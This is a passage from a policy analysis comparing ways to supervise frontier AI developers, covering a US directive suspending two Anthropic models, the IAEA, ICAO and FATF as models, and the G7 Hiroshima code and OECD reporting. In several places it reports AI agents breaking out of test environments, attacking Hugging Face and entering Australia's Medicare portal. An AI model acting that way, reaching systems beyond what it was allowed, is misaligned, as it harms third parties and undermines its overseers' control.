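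Supervision by one state can also affect people in others. A US export control directive that Anthropic received on 12 June 2026 made it suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The directive gave no specific details of the national security concern. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

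CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* stresses that the government did not demand a general shutdown, but Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers to make sure it complied, and they stayed unavailable for 18 days. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. A company with such controls could have kept serving Americans while cutting off everyone else.

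People who favour national supervision can fairly cite this episode. The US government wanted to end foreign access to two models and succeeded the same day, which no international body could have done. But the directive restricted who could use the models and, as far as Anthropic described it, did not require anyone to examine how the company built or tested them. Customers in other countries lost a service without their governments having any say, and had no way to judge whether the danger was real. If it was, those governments presumably had an interest in knowing about it too.

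### Leaving it to the states that host developers

The case for leaving supervision to host states is stronger than advocates of a world agency tend to admit. The United States has legal power over the offices, staff and computers of OpenAI and Anthropic, and can use it without first negotiating with anyone. If American inspectors had been reviewing OpenAI's test records in June, they might have found the Medicare breach within days, and Australians would have benefited without a treaty.

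American governments have started to act, with Executive Order 14409 at the federal level and state laws in California and Illinois. An executive order mainly directs federal agencies, and a later president can revoke it, so other countries cannot rely on it lasting.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, already reflects the claim about timing. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. That deadline probably did not apply to the Medicare breach, because the act defines such incidents largely by death, injury or catastrophic risk. If it had applied, and OpenAI had discovered the breach on 12 August, the report would have been due on 27 August,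 two weeks before OpenAI emailed Australia. But the report would have gone to the California office, which the act allows to share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies. The act does not list foreign governments.

This is the main gap in supervision by the host state. American officials answer to Americans, so they may reasonably give a minor breach of an Australian website less attention than Australians would like. They also have no authority over developers in China, however well they supervise American ones.

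Countries without frontier developers can also legislate. On 10 November, Australia accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare affair. It plans to create a new regulator and require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). But the recommendations are only for officials to "consider" mandatory reporting, and according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), they set no rule or start date. The prime minister has promised national AI laws early next year (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*).

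Australia will be able to fine a company that does business there, much as the EU AI Act applies to companies that sell in Europe. Examining a model that exists only on a developer's computers in the United States will be harder, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one. Australia also withheld the review's findings, though it published the recommendations, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports, citing the Guardian.

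### Leaving it to the companies

Companies know their own systems best, and they deserve some credit for their conduct in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic found most of these breaches themselves by reviewing their logs, then made the breaches public. OpenAI also gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited its investigators back twice when they raised questions about the data.

In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The voluntary accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police", provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee.

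An outside auditor could help, but how much depends on the terms of access, as METR's visit to OpenAI shows. OpenAI set the dates and questions that the investigators could cover and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing. An inspector with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about this, because its access would not depend on an invitation.

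The companies have not been consistently vigilant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments before the models reached Hugging Face. Anthropic published its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. Under a voluntary system, a developer that reviewed nothing would have had nothing to disclose and might have looked safer than both.

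OpenAI no longer defends relying on goodwill alone. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying it is "better to inform, even with partial information". The promise is welcome, but it came after the breach was public and OpenAI had apologised. The White House Accord is between American companies and the American president, and it gives the Australian government no commitments it can enforce.

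### Taking only what crosses borders

A more moderate position accepts that some matters need international treatment. It would make incident warnings international, and perhaps the definition of an incident, but leave the rest, including testing and enforcement, to national governments. Its advantages are that it asks states to give up little, fits the nuclear precedent, and would have dealt with the 29 days in which OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach and Australia did not.

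It is hard to know which matters cross borders. On 18 June, OpenAI, an American company, was running an internal evaluation on its own computers, which appeared to be a domestic matter. It became an international incident when the agent entered an Australian server, but nobody at OpenAI realised this for weeks. A body limited to cross-border matters would have had no reason to get involved until then. It would depend on each host state to watch its developers closely enough to notice such cases, and to tell the other states about them. If the host state did not look, or preferred to keep quiet, the international body would need its own way of checking.

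## What a supervisor needs: mandate, access, facilities and power to act

An international body with its own way of checking developers would need, according to the second premise, both a mandate and facilities. Those two words are too broad to test a forum against. An inspector might have the right to enter a company's offices but no way of knowing when to go, or a laboratory might test a model thoroughly although nobody had agreed what a bad result would be. It helps to split the premise into nine requirements:

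1. a mandate that covers the development of AI as well as its sale
2. reach over the states where developers work
3. notice of training runs and incidents
4. access to models, records and sites
5. staff, computing power and secure premises
6. a standard to judge against
7. verification, meaning independent evidence that developers have done what they declared
8. power to stop something, or to report to a body that can
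9. speed, meaning that the supervisor finishes a check before the developer takes the next risky step

### One training run

Suppose a Canadian company plans to train a frontier model over four months, using one data centre at home and another it rents in Norway. In the third month, its engineers start using an unfinished version to write code. In the fourth, its testers find that the model can break into well-defended computer networks. The company plans to start selling the model two months later. An international supervisor exists and meets every requirement except one.

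A supervisor with no mandate over development has to wait until the company sells the model. By then the company's engineers have been using it for about three months.

A supervisor's reach depends more on which states have joined than on how many. If a Canadian company uses a data centre in Norway, and Norway is a member but Canada is not, inspectors can visit the data centre and count the chips. They have no such access to the test results or the people who could explain them, because both are in Canada.

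Without notice of a training run, the supervisor may not know about it until it is over. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that until recently governments learned of new models only when companies announced them or chose to tell officials beforehand. A duty to give notice should work better for training runs than for incidents, because a company knows when it is starting a four-month training run, whereas OpenAI apparently took 54 days to find out about the Medicare breach.

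An inspector who can use only the version of a model on sale will mostly learn how well its safeguards work. She also needs the company's test records and a version without the safeguards. Belfield expects independent testers to need special access to models and perhaps to their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model.

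A supervisor's facilities have to include secure premises, partly because if someone stole a model's weights from the supervisor, it would have helped cause the harm it was meant to prevent. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for AI developers. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A supervisor that held models from several companies would be a more tempting target than any one of them. It could avoid this by testing on the companies' own computers, but then it would have to trust those computers. It would also need skilled staff and enough computing power to run long tests repeatedly.

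Now suppose the supervisor's testers find that the model gets into a protected network in three attempts out of ten. Without a standard to judge that result against, they can't draw a conclusion from it. The company can call it acceptable and Norway can call it alarming without either breaking a rule.

Without verification, the supervisor has to believe what the company tells it. The company could declare one training run and carry out two, or submit a weaker version of the model for testing. Without power to act, the supervisor can establish that the model is dangerous and then watch the company sell it. And if the supervisor needs seven months to assemble a team and negotiate entry, its inspectors arrive after the sale has begun, however good their powers are. (How long states would need to create such a supervisor is a separate matter, which belongs to the fourth premise.)

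The second premise is therefore roughly right but incomplete. A mandate and facilities cover most of the list, but a forum could have both and still lack a standard or work too slowly. The work can also be divided. For example, Canada's regulator could test the model while an international body checked the regulator. Three existing organisations do this in different ways, and each has operated for decades, long enough for problems to emerge.

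### The International Atomic Energy Agency

People who want an international supervisor for AI often cite the IAEA, because its inspectors can enter nuclear plants to check that material isn't being diverted to weapons. The agency calls these checks "safeguards". Article XII of its Statute gives inspectors "access at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for nuclear material, and to anyone whose job involves safeguarded material or equipment. The agency can also examine reactor designs and require operators to keep and produce records.

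When inspectors find a violation, they report it to the agency's Director General, who must pass the report to its Board of Governors, a group of member states. The Board calls on the state to correct the violation and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can also cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials, but this penalty works only on states that want the agency's help.

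These rights depend on consent, since Article III allows the agency to apply safeguards to a state's own activities "at the request of a State". When the Statute came into force in 1957, a government that neither asked for safeguards nor took part in an arrangement that included them was not subject to inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, changed this by obliging every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. Such a state still consents, but it does so by joining the treaty and cannot choose which of its plants to offer. According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force by 30 June 2025.

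Even with an agreement in place, inspectors may be unable to establish whether a state is complying. For 2024, the IAEA could conclude for only 75 states that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 92, it could vouch only for the material that governments had declared. Of those, 31 had no additional protocol in force, which would have given inspectors more information and access to more places. The other 61 did, but the agency was still evaluating whether they were hiding anything. The same problem would arise with the Canadian company's training runs, since checking a declared run is much easier than showing that there was no other.

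The NPT's treatment of the great powers is a worse precedent. The five states that the treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) accept safeguards under voluntary agreements, which cover selected facilities and allow them to withdraw material. So the IAEA's strictest checks apply to states without nuclear weapons. A supervisor of frontier AI would have to do the opposite and begin with the United States and China.

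Even where the United States admits inspectors, it sets its own conditions. The IAEA Statute lets a host government send officials along with inspectors, provided they cause no delay. The U.S. Code's *IAEA inspections and visits* requires such an escort at all times and bars inspectors from countries that the State Department lists as supporters of terrorism. An AI supervisor should expect at least as much caution from a government that regards its companies' models as a national security matter.

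The agency's facilities are modest for the size of its task. IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* puts the department's staff at about 870, including a core of about 275 inspectors who regularly travel to sites. The headline of heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives a higher number of inspectors, perhaps because it includes people who travel less often. In 2024 the agency carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 locations.

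The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, of which €171.4 million is for nuclear verification. The verification budget comes to about €130,000 per location, including analysis at headquarters. Belfield expected frontier training runs to cost billions of dollars each before long, which is more than the whole verification budget. An AI supervisor would only have to test models, which costs far less than training them, but it would compete for staff with the companies that train them.

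Member states have kept the IAEA's budget flat despite inflation. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) calls the effect "real cuts" in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) and warns that the cuts cannot continue without harming the agency's work. Some members also pay late. The EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* reports that €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed for 2025, was still outstanding.

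The IAEA also needs laboratories to analyse the samples its inspectors take. It has its own safeguards laboratory near Vienna and works with a network of others in member states. An AI supervisor could likewise borrow testing capacity from national institutes, though borrowed capacity is less dependable. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists replacing critical laboratory instruments among its top priorities for outside support. The regular budget pays for inspections, while improvements increasingly depend on voluntary contributions.

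Iran shows how the whole system can stall. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors into the damaged facilities since. Before the attacks, the IAEA had calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far below the 90 percent needed for a bomb. In June 2026 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the material at those sites, meaning it could not tell where the uranium was or whether anyone had moved it (IAEA, 2026).

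In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In October Grossi told the Council that access was Iran's "legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). On 19 November, four Western governments were still pressing Iran to let the inspectors return (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

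The IAEA had a mandate, trained inspectors and a route to the Security Council, but it still could not gain access for 17 months. It would be unfair to judge the agency only by a country at war, a situation it calls unprecedented. Its earlier inspections are also the reason there is a figure for the missing uranium.

### The International Civil Aviation Organization

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency founded under a 1944 treaty, audits states rather than inspecting airlines the way the IAEA inspects reactors. Its auditors visit a country's aviation authority and examine whether it has adequate laws, enough qualified inspectors, a sound way of licensing airlines and pilots, and a record of following up on safety problems. They compare their findings with standards that member states have agreed through ICAO.

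ICAO can publish a "significant safety concern" if its auditors find that a state is failing to deal with a serious danger, but it cannot ground aircraft. Other governments decide how to respond. In 2015, auditors found that Thailand's aviation authority had certified airlines without adequate checks. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating. ICAO withdrew its concern in 2017, after Thailand had begun recertifying its international airlines.

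A supervisor built this way would ask the Canadian regulator whether it knew about the training run, had people who could test the resulting model, and could stop its sale. The supervisor would need far fewer engineers and no copies of the company's model weights. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an AI organisation that would certify states in this way, partly because countries with leading developers would worry less about their companies' secrets leaking.

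But the method assumes there is a competent national regulator to audit. Most countries had an aviation authority long before ICAO audited it. Few have a regulator that can examine a frontier model, so in many countries an auditor could do little more than report that nobody was supervising frontier models. That report might still be useful if the country had a frontier developer.

### The Financial Action Task Force

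The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the most relevant of the three to a reader of G7 communiqués because it originated in one. At their Paris summit in July 1989, the G7 leaders decided, without a treaty, to convene G7 members and other interested countries in a task force on money laundering. By April 1990, the task force had produced forty recommendations, which it has since revised several times.

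FATF checks compliance by mutual evaluation. A team of specialists, mostly officials from other countries, reads a state's laws and then visits for about two weeks to interview regulators, police, prosecutors and banks. The team rates how closely the laws match the recommendations and, separately, how well they work in practice. The other members discuss the report before FATF publishes it.

FATF may put states with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists, known informally as the grey list and the black list. A country on the grey list has agreed to fix its problems under closer monitoring. FATF calls on other states to apply extra checks or countermeasures to countries on the black list. Foreign banks take both lists into account, so being listed can make moving money in and out of a country slower and more expensive. FATF put South Africa on the grey list in 2023, for instance, and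 removed it in 2025 after the government tightened its laws and stepped up investigations.

FATF therefore has influence without legal power to punish a state, but that influence is uneven. In 2016 its evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies, but FATF did not list it. Listing would probably have had little effect anyway, because foreign banks can hardly avoid dealing with American ones. This unevenness is the central difficulty for AI, because a public list would put the most pressure on countries that depend on others for their models and chips, and the least on the United States, where much of the supervision would have to take place.

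### How strong a mandate has to be at the start

The nine requirements look like this for the three bodies:

| Requirement | IAEA | ICAO | FATF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Nuclear material and plants, where states have accepted safeguards | States' oversight of civil aviation | States' action against money laundering and related crimes |
| Reach | 191 states with agreements | Nearly every state | Members, plus others through regional bodies |
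| Notice | Reports on material and plant designs | States report where they depart from the standards | States submit information before a visit |
| Access | Plants, records and staff | Mainly the national authority | Officials, and interviews with banks |
| Facilities | Inspectors and laboratories | Auditors | Small secretariat and borrowed assessors |
| Standard | Defined materials and quantities | Agreed technical standards | Forty recommendations |
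| Verification | Measurements, samples and cameras | Documents, interviews and observation | Documents and interviews |
| Power | Reports to the Security Council | Publishes concerns | Publishes lists |
| Speed | Aims to detect the most serious diversions within about a month | Often years between audits | Usually years between evaluations |

None of the three can force a state to do anything. Trager and colleagues note that the IAEA only refers violations to the Security Council, which may or may not act. The requirement for power should therefore not be so strict that every working organisation would fail it. A forum can meet it by reporting to someone who can act and has a reason to.

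A mandate does not have to begin with a treaty. FATF's began with a political decision, and the Institute for Law & AI counts loose groupings of states such as the G7 among international institutions. The Institute also observes that American policy has been shifting towards non-binding agreements, so a treaty may be a harder starting point with the United States, the country that matters most.

The three histories also suggest that strong checks take time to develop. The NPT came into force 13 years after the IAEA's Statute. ICAO made its safety audits compulsory in 1999, more than half a century after the 1944 treaty. Even FATF, the quickest of them, did not publish its first list of uncooperative countries until 2000. Governments could move faster on AI if they were frightened enough, but these examples suggest that a weak body, even one that eventually grows strong, is likely to stay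 weak for a decade or more.

### What does not carry over to AI

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage that AI inspectors would lack, which is that uranium cannot be in two places at once. They can do a sum at the end of each period:

missing material = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms, receives 20, ships 30 and has 80 left, then 10 kilograms are missing. Measurements are never exact, so inspectors allow for some error but investigate large gaps.

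The sum does not work for model weights, because a thief who copies them leaves the original in place and the company's stock is unchanged. Nobody can undo the loss, either. The IAEA's Board can ask a state to return nuclear material, but a state that returned a set of weights might have kept copies. An AI supervisor would therefore have to do most of its work before the weights leaked, which makes notice and speed more important than in the nuclear case.

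Nuclear inspectors also know what they are looking for. The IAEA's Statute defines the material of concern by isotope, such as plutonium-239 or uranium enriched in uranium-235. In practice, the agency also uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent contain about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. People argue about what Iran intends to do with the uranium, but not much about whether that amount is dangerous.

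AI has no equivalent. The closest is a threshold for the computing power used in training, counted in basic arithmetical operations. Belfield describes 10²⁶ operations as an emerging standard in 2024 and concedes that regulating by capability would be more direct. Governments use computing power because they can know it before training, whereas developers often discover what a model can do only afterwards.

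A computing-power threshold is a reasonable way to decide which training runs to examine, but a poor measure of danger. Suppose a Canadian company used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model and gave notice as required. If better methods let a rival build an equally capable model a year later with a quarter of the computing power, the rival would use 5 × 10²⁵ operations, fall below the threshold and not have to notify anyone. Lowering the threshold would cover the rival's model, but also many harmless ones.

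The nuclear comparison works better for chips. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, and the specialised chips come from very few suppliers. Belfield finds that many steps in the supply chain involve only one to three companies, while the nuclear-related goods that governments control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. An inspector might therefore detect a large training run more easily than a secret nuclear plant, but would still have to work out whether the resulting model was dangerous.

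An international AI supervisor that audited states would still lack an agreed threshold for dangerous AI. ICAO's auditors check whether a competent authority is properly deciding which flights are safe, rather than judging particular flights themselves. An AI supervisor could likewise start by checking whether each national regulator receives notice of training runs, tests models before release and has the power to stop a sale. States could probably agree on those procedures sooner than on a definition of dangerous AI. But aviation regulators have learned from decades of accidents which procedures prevent crashes, and AI regulators have no comparable record. Canada's AI regulator could follow every agreed step, find that a model breaks into protected networks in three of ten attempts, and still have no agreed basis for deciding whether the company may sell it.

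## The G7 and OECD since 2023: a voluntary code and company reports

A Canadian company in that position would get some guidance from a code of conduct that the G7, which includes Canada, published in October 2023. Five months earlier, the G7 had said it wanted to identify gaps in technology governance, and the code was its main response. The code gives developers common instructions, but each company decides whether to follow them. The OECD now publishes companies' own reports on how they follow the code.

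### Eleven actions for developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023) offers "voluntary guidance" to developers of the most advanced AI systems. *Hiroshima AI Process*, a guide by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group, summarises the code's 11 actions. Under the code, developers should look for risks, watch for vulnerabilities after release, report publicly, share information, adopt policies for managing risk, and keep their systems secure. They should also make AI-generated content traceable, support safety research, apply AI to global challenges, help develop technical standards, and protect the data they feed into their models.

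These actions apply throughout the life of an AI system, so the Canadian company should start looking for risks long before it sells anything. But it has to decide for itself how much risk to accept, because none of the actions specifies a test result at which a developer should stop training a model or cancel its release.

In guiding principles that accompany the code, the G7 asked organisations to follow such actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules. The G7 therefore intended the code partly as a stopgap, so it seems unfair to criticise it for lacking the force of law, but critics can reasonably ask whether anyone can tell which companies follow it.

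### What a company files

In March 2024, G7 ministers met in Trento, Italy, and asked the OECD to find tools for "monitoring the application" of the code. The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations that summer and launched the finished version in February 2025 as the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Reporting Framework.

According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), an organisation could originally file a report if it developed or deployed advanced AI systems and was in a country that belonged to the OECD or GPAI, or that adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI. The OECD's definition of an advanced AI system was broad and would cover a spam filter, since it required only a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions.

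The organisation then answered 39 questions, with no page limit, in seven sections:

1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and securing information
3. publishing information about AI systems
4. internal governance and handling of incidents
5. labelling and tracing AI-generated content
6. research on safety and on risks to society
7. benefits to people and the wider world

The OECD publishes each organisation's report in full under that organisation's name and invites yearly updates. It says it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publishing them. Organisations that commit to the code and complete a report are also listed under the "HAIP Brand". Inside Global Tech's *OECD Launches Voluntary Reporting Framework on AI Risk Management Practices* (2025) points out that this listing is neither an official endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

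Organisations must leave confidential information out of their reports. This is sensible for a public website, but it excludes much of what a supervisor would want to see. The Canadian company could report that it tests its models for hacking ability, but it would probably treat the result, three successful break-ins out of ten attempts, as confidential.

### Who has taken part

| Date | Participation |
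|---|---|
| April 2025 | 19 organisations in the first published reports |
| September 2025 | 20 organisations in the OECD's analysis |
| Late November 2025 | 24 organisations |
| Early May 2026 | 25 organisations |
| 28 May 2026 | More than 50 pledges to report under version 2.0 |
| 2 October 2026 | 31 reports published under version 2.0 |
| 30 November 2026 | 35 reports published under version 2.0 |

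Pledges have not reliably led to reports. At the launch of version 2.0, the OECD (2026) listed roughly 55 organizations that had pledged to report. By the end of November, only about 20 of them had a new report on the OECD's register. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that had not yet reported. Reporting was still open, so some of them may be late.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have reported in both rounds, which is an achievement for a voluntary scheme. Meta, xAI and all the Chinese developers have reported in neither. Bogen and colleagues also found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped design the framework had filed a report.

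Governments seem able to recruit participants at home. None of the first 25 reports came from French organisations, but ten of the next 35 did, after France took over the G7 presidency and launched version 2.0 in Paris. No organisation from Britain or Italy appears in either round, even though both countries are in the G7 and the OECD got its task at a meeting in Italy.

Many of the participants have little to do with frontier AI. A preparatory school in South Korea has filed twice, and RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, filed in 2026. Version 2.0 encourages this breadth because organisations now say whether they are model developers, application developers or deployers, and can concentrate on the questions that suit their role. The OECD's press release said the changes extended the framework "beyond large model developers", and particularly emphasised small and medium-sized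 firms.

A small firm that writes down who is responsible for its AI tools may well run them better afterwards, and its customers may find the report useful. But outsiders do not necessarily learn more about the few companies that train frontier models when more firms file reports. If 30 more transport operators filed next year, participation would nearly double without strengthening supervision of the frontier companies.

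### Whether the reports can be compared

Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025), in *How are AI developers managing risks?*, analysed reports from 20 organisations for the OECD. They found that many organisations tested their systems by attacking them, and developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger additional safeguards. Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses gave information mainly through contracts. These findings rest on the organisations' own accounts, and the OECD's summary of the analysis, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, describes comparability between reports as "sometimes limited".

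Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, which ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated more on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents, which companies can change or delete later.

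Even two reports of the same kind might lack the detail needed to compare them. Many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", so a company could answer yes without explaining how. Companies described testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or other results. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller firms and referred readers to documents they had already published.

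Bogen and colleagues are mostly sympathetic to the framework, which makes their criticism more convincing. They report that preparing an answer could help a company find gaps in its procedures and settle who was responsible for what. Brookings, which published the study with the Center for Democracy and Technology, receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

Version 2.0 combines tick-box answers with written ones, so readers can count how many organisations claim to follow a practice. OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026) gives these counts for AI agents. Of the 31 reporting organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those have specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight of the 26 describe assessments that cover the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach as well as the model. Some of the other 18 may do this without describing it, but the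 low number is still worrying because the trouble in the summer of 2026 came from agents reaching systems outside their tests.

No full analysis has appeared yet. The OECD first asked for reports by 1 September 2026 to include them in its next review. *Inside AI risk management*, an OECD blog post of 23 November, says the analysis will now draw on reports submitted by 15 January 2027.

### Kananaskis and Évian

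While the OECD was collecting its first reports, G7 leaders turned to promoting the use of AI. In their statement from Kananaskis, Canada (G7, 2025), they made four commitments, on the public sector, small businesses, energy and partnerships with developing countries. None was about overseeing developers. In an attached roadmap, they promised to help small firms go from being "AI-aware to being AI-powered". They mentioned the Hiroshima process as a way to build trust so that more businesses would adopt AI.

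The G7 leaders returned to frontier models at Évian in June 2026. They referred questions to finance ministers and central bank governors, including the effects on banks, productivity and jobs. The group's cyber experts were to identify best practices "as appropriate". In their statement, the leaders set no deadline and assigned nobody to examine a model.

Dividing the work this way makes some sense. A model that finds flaws in banking software is a problem for financial regulators, who have authority over banks but much less over the company that trained the model.

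At a working lunch during the summit, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the governments to do more, telling them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

Many delegates were more urgently concerned about the US order that had cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models three days before the summit opened, and some wanted a way around it. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* reports, citing diplomatic sources, that they discussed an exemption for a limited number of "trusted partners", mainly with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The partners could be countries or companies. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* adds that they would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences.

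French President Emmanuel Macron said he expected progress on access within weeks. But the leaders' joint statement did not mention the scheme, and the press reports from Évian describe only discussions. Anthropic's models were available again by about the end of June, which removed some of the urgency. It is unclear whether governments ever set up the scheme.

Even if they had, the partners would have gained permission to use the models, but not a right to examine how Anthropic built and tested them. The EU came closer to asking for such a right, since it wanted access to Mythos to study the model's implications. Either way, the other six members were asking the United States for a favour, and the G7 had no procedure that entitled them to an answer.

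### The nine requirements applied

| Requirement | What the G7 and OECD provide | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A code that covers development, and a request that the OECD monitor volunteers | Partly |
| Reach | The United States and six other members, but not China | Partly |
| Notice | Reports about once a year, with no duty to announce training runs or incidents | No |
| Access | Whatever companies choose to publish | No |
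| Facilities | Staff who publish and analyse reports, but no provision for testing models | No |
| Standard | Eleven broad actions | Partly |
| Verification | None | No |
| Power to act | None over companies, though each member can use its own laws | No |
| Speed | Sometimes months between receiving a report and publishing it | No |

The G7's best feature is its reach, because its members include the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. But the United States has not agreed to let the other members or the OECD examine its companies. G7 members also have not coordinated their legal powers, for example by agreeing that each will require its own developers to report.

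The dates on the OECD's register show that annual reports don't give timely notice of incidents. OpenAI's first report appeared on 15 April 2025 and its second on 2 October 2026. Between those dates, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and entered Australia's Medicare portal. The register lists Anthropic's second report under the second quarter of 2026, so it presumably predates the company's own disclosure in July, but the OECD published it about two months after that disclosure. None of this breaks the framework's rules, because the OECD designed the framework to describe how companies manage risk, not to warn of emergencies.

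Companies in the Hiroshima process have resisted anything like the ratings that the Financial Action Task Force gives to countries. When researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed a way of scoring the reports, participants objected, partly because ranking might penalise honesty. The concern is valid while nobody checks the reports, because a company that admits a weakness would score worse than one that hides it. But it is a better argument for verifying the reports than against scoring them, since an assessor who checked them could mark down the company that hid the problem.

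### The case for a like-minded club

Supporters of the G7 could reply that a club of seven is still useful because it can agree quickly on a text that other countries can then adopt. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (2024), call the 2023 framework the first policy package of its kind agreed by the G7's democratic leaders and a promising sign of international alignment.

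The claim about speed holds for the code but not for the company reports. The G7 produced its code five months after the Hiroshima summit, while the Financial Action Task Force took about nine months to produce its first recommendations. But the OECD did not publish any company reports until April 2025, almost two years after the summit.

Supporters can cite the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Japan launched in May 2024 for supporting governments, as evidence of adoption. By March 2026 it had 66 member countries and regions, according to CAIDP, and 38 organisations had joined a parallel partners' group. Some member countries do not belong to the OECD, so the code has spread well beyond the countries that wrote it. But supporting the process requires little of a government. As of January 2026, organisations in 13 Friends Group countries, including Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates,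 could not file a report.

Businesses like the process too. Jiji Press's *Japanese, U.S. Biz Leaders Call for AI Governance Cooperation* (2026) reports that Japanese and U.S. business leaders urged their governments to promote risk management based on it. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, a Salesforce executive calls fragmentation "the real threat" and argues for a common framework. Companies have an obvious reason to prefer voluntary rules, so their support is weak evidence that the code makes them safer and better evidence that a shared questionnaire saves them work.

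It is also hard to tell how much of the influence on companies comes from the G7. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, notes that companies' reports emphasised the influence of EU legislation on their governance. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared version 2.0 of the questionnaire with the EU's rules. It found that 80 percent of the questions concern matters the EU rules cover, and that 58 percent of those questions, or about 46 percent of the whole questionnaire, align at least partly with EU requirements. A company that already collects evidence for European regulators can reuse it for the OECD. In such cases, the company probably changed its behaviour because of the law, and the questionnaire made the change visible.

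CAIDP, a member of the partners' group, welcomed the Hiroshima process as "critical progress". But in June 2025 it told G7 leaders that voluntary commitments would not provide enough legal clarity to protect human rights, and asked them to turn the principles into enforceable law. The G7's guiding principles anticipated that norms could lead to laws, but three years after the code, the G7 has not committed its members to making any of the 11 actions compulsory.

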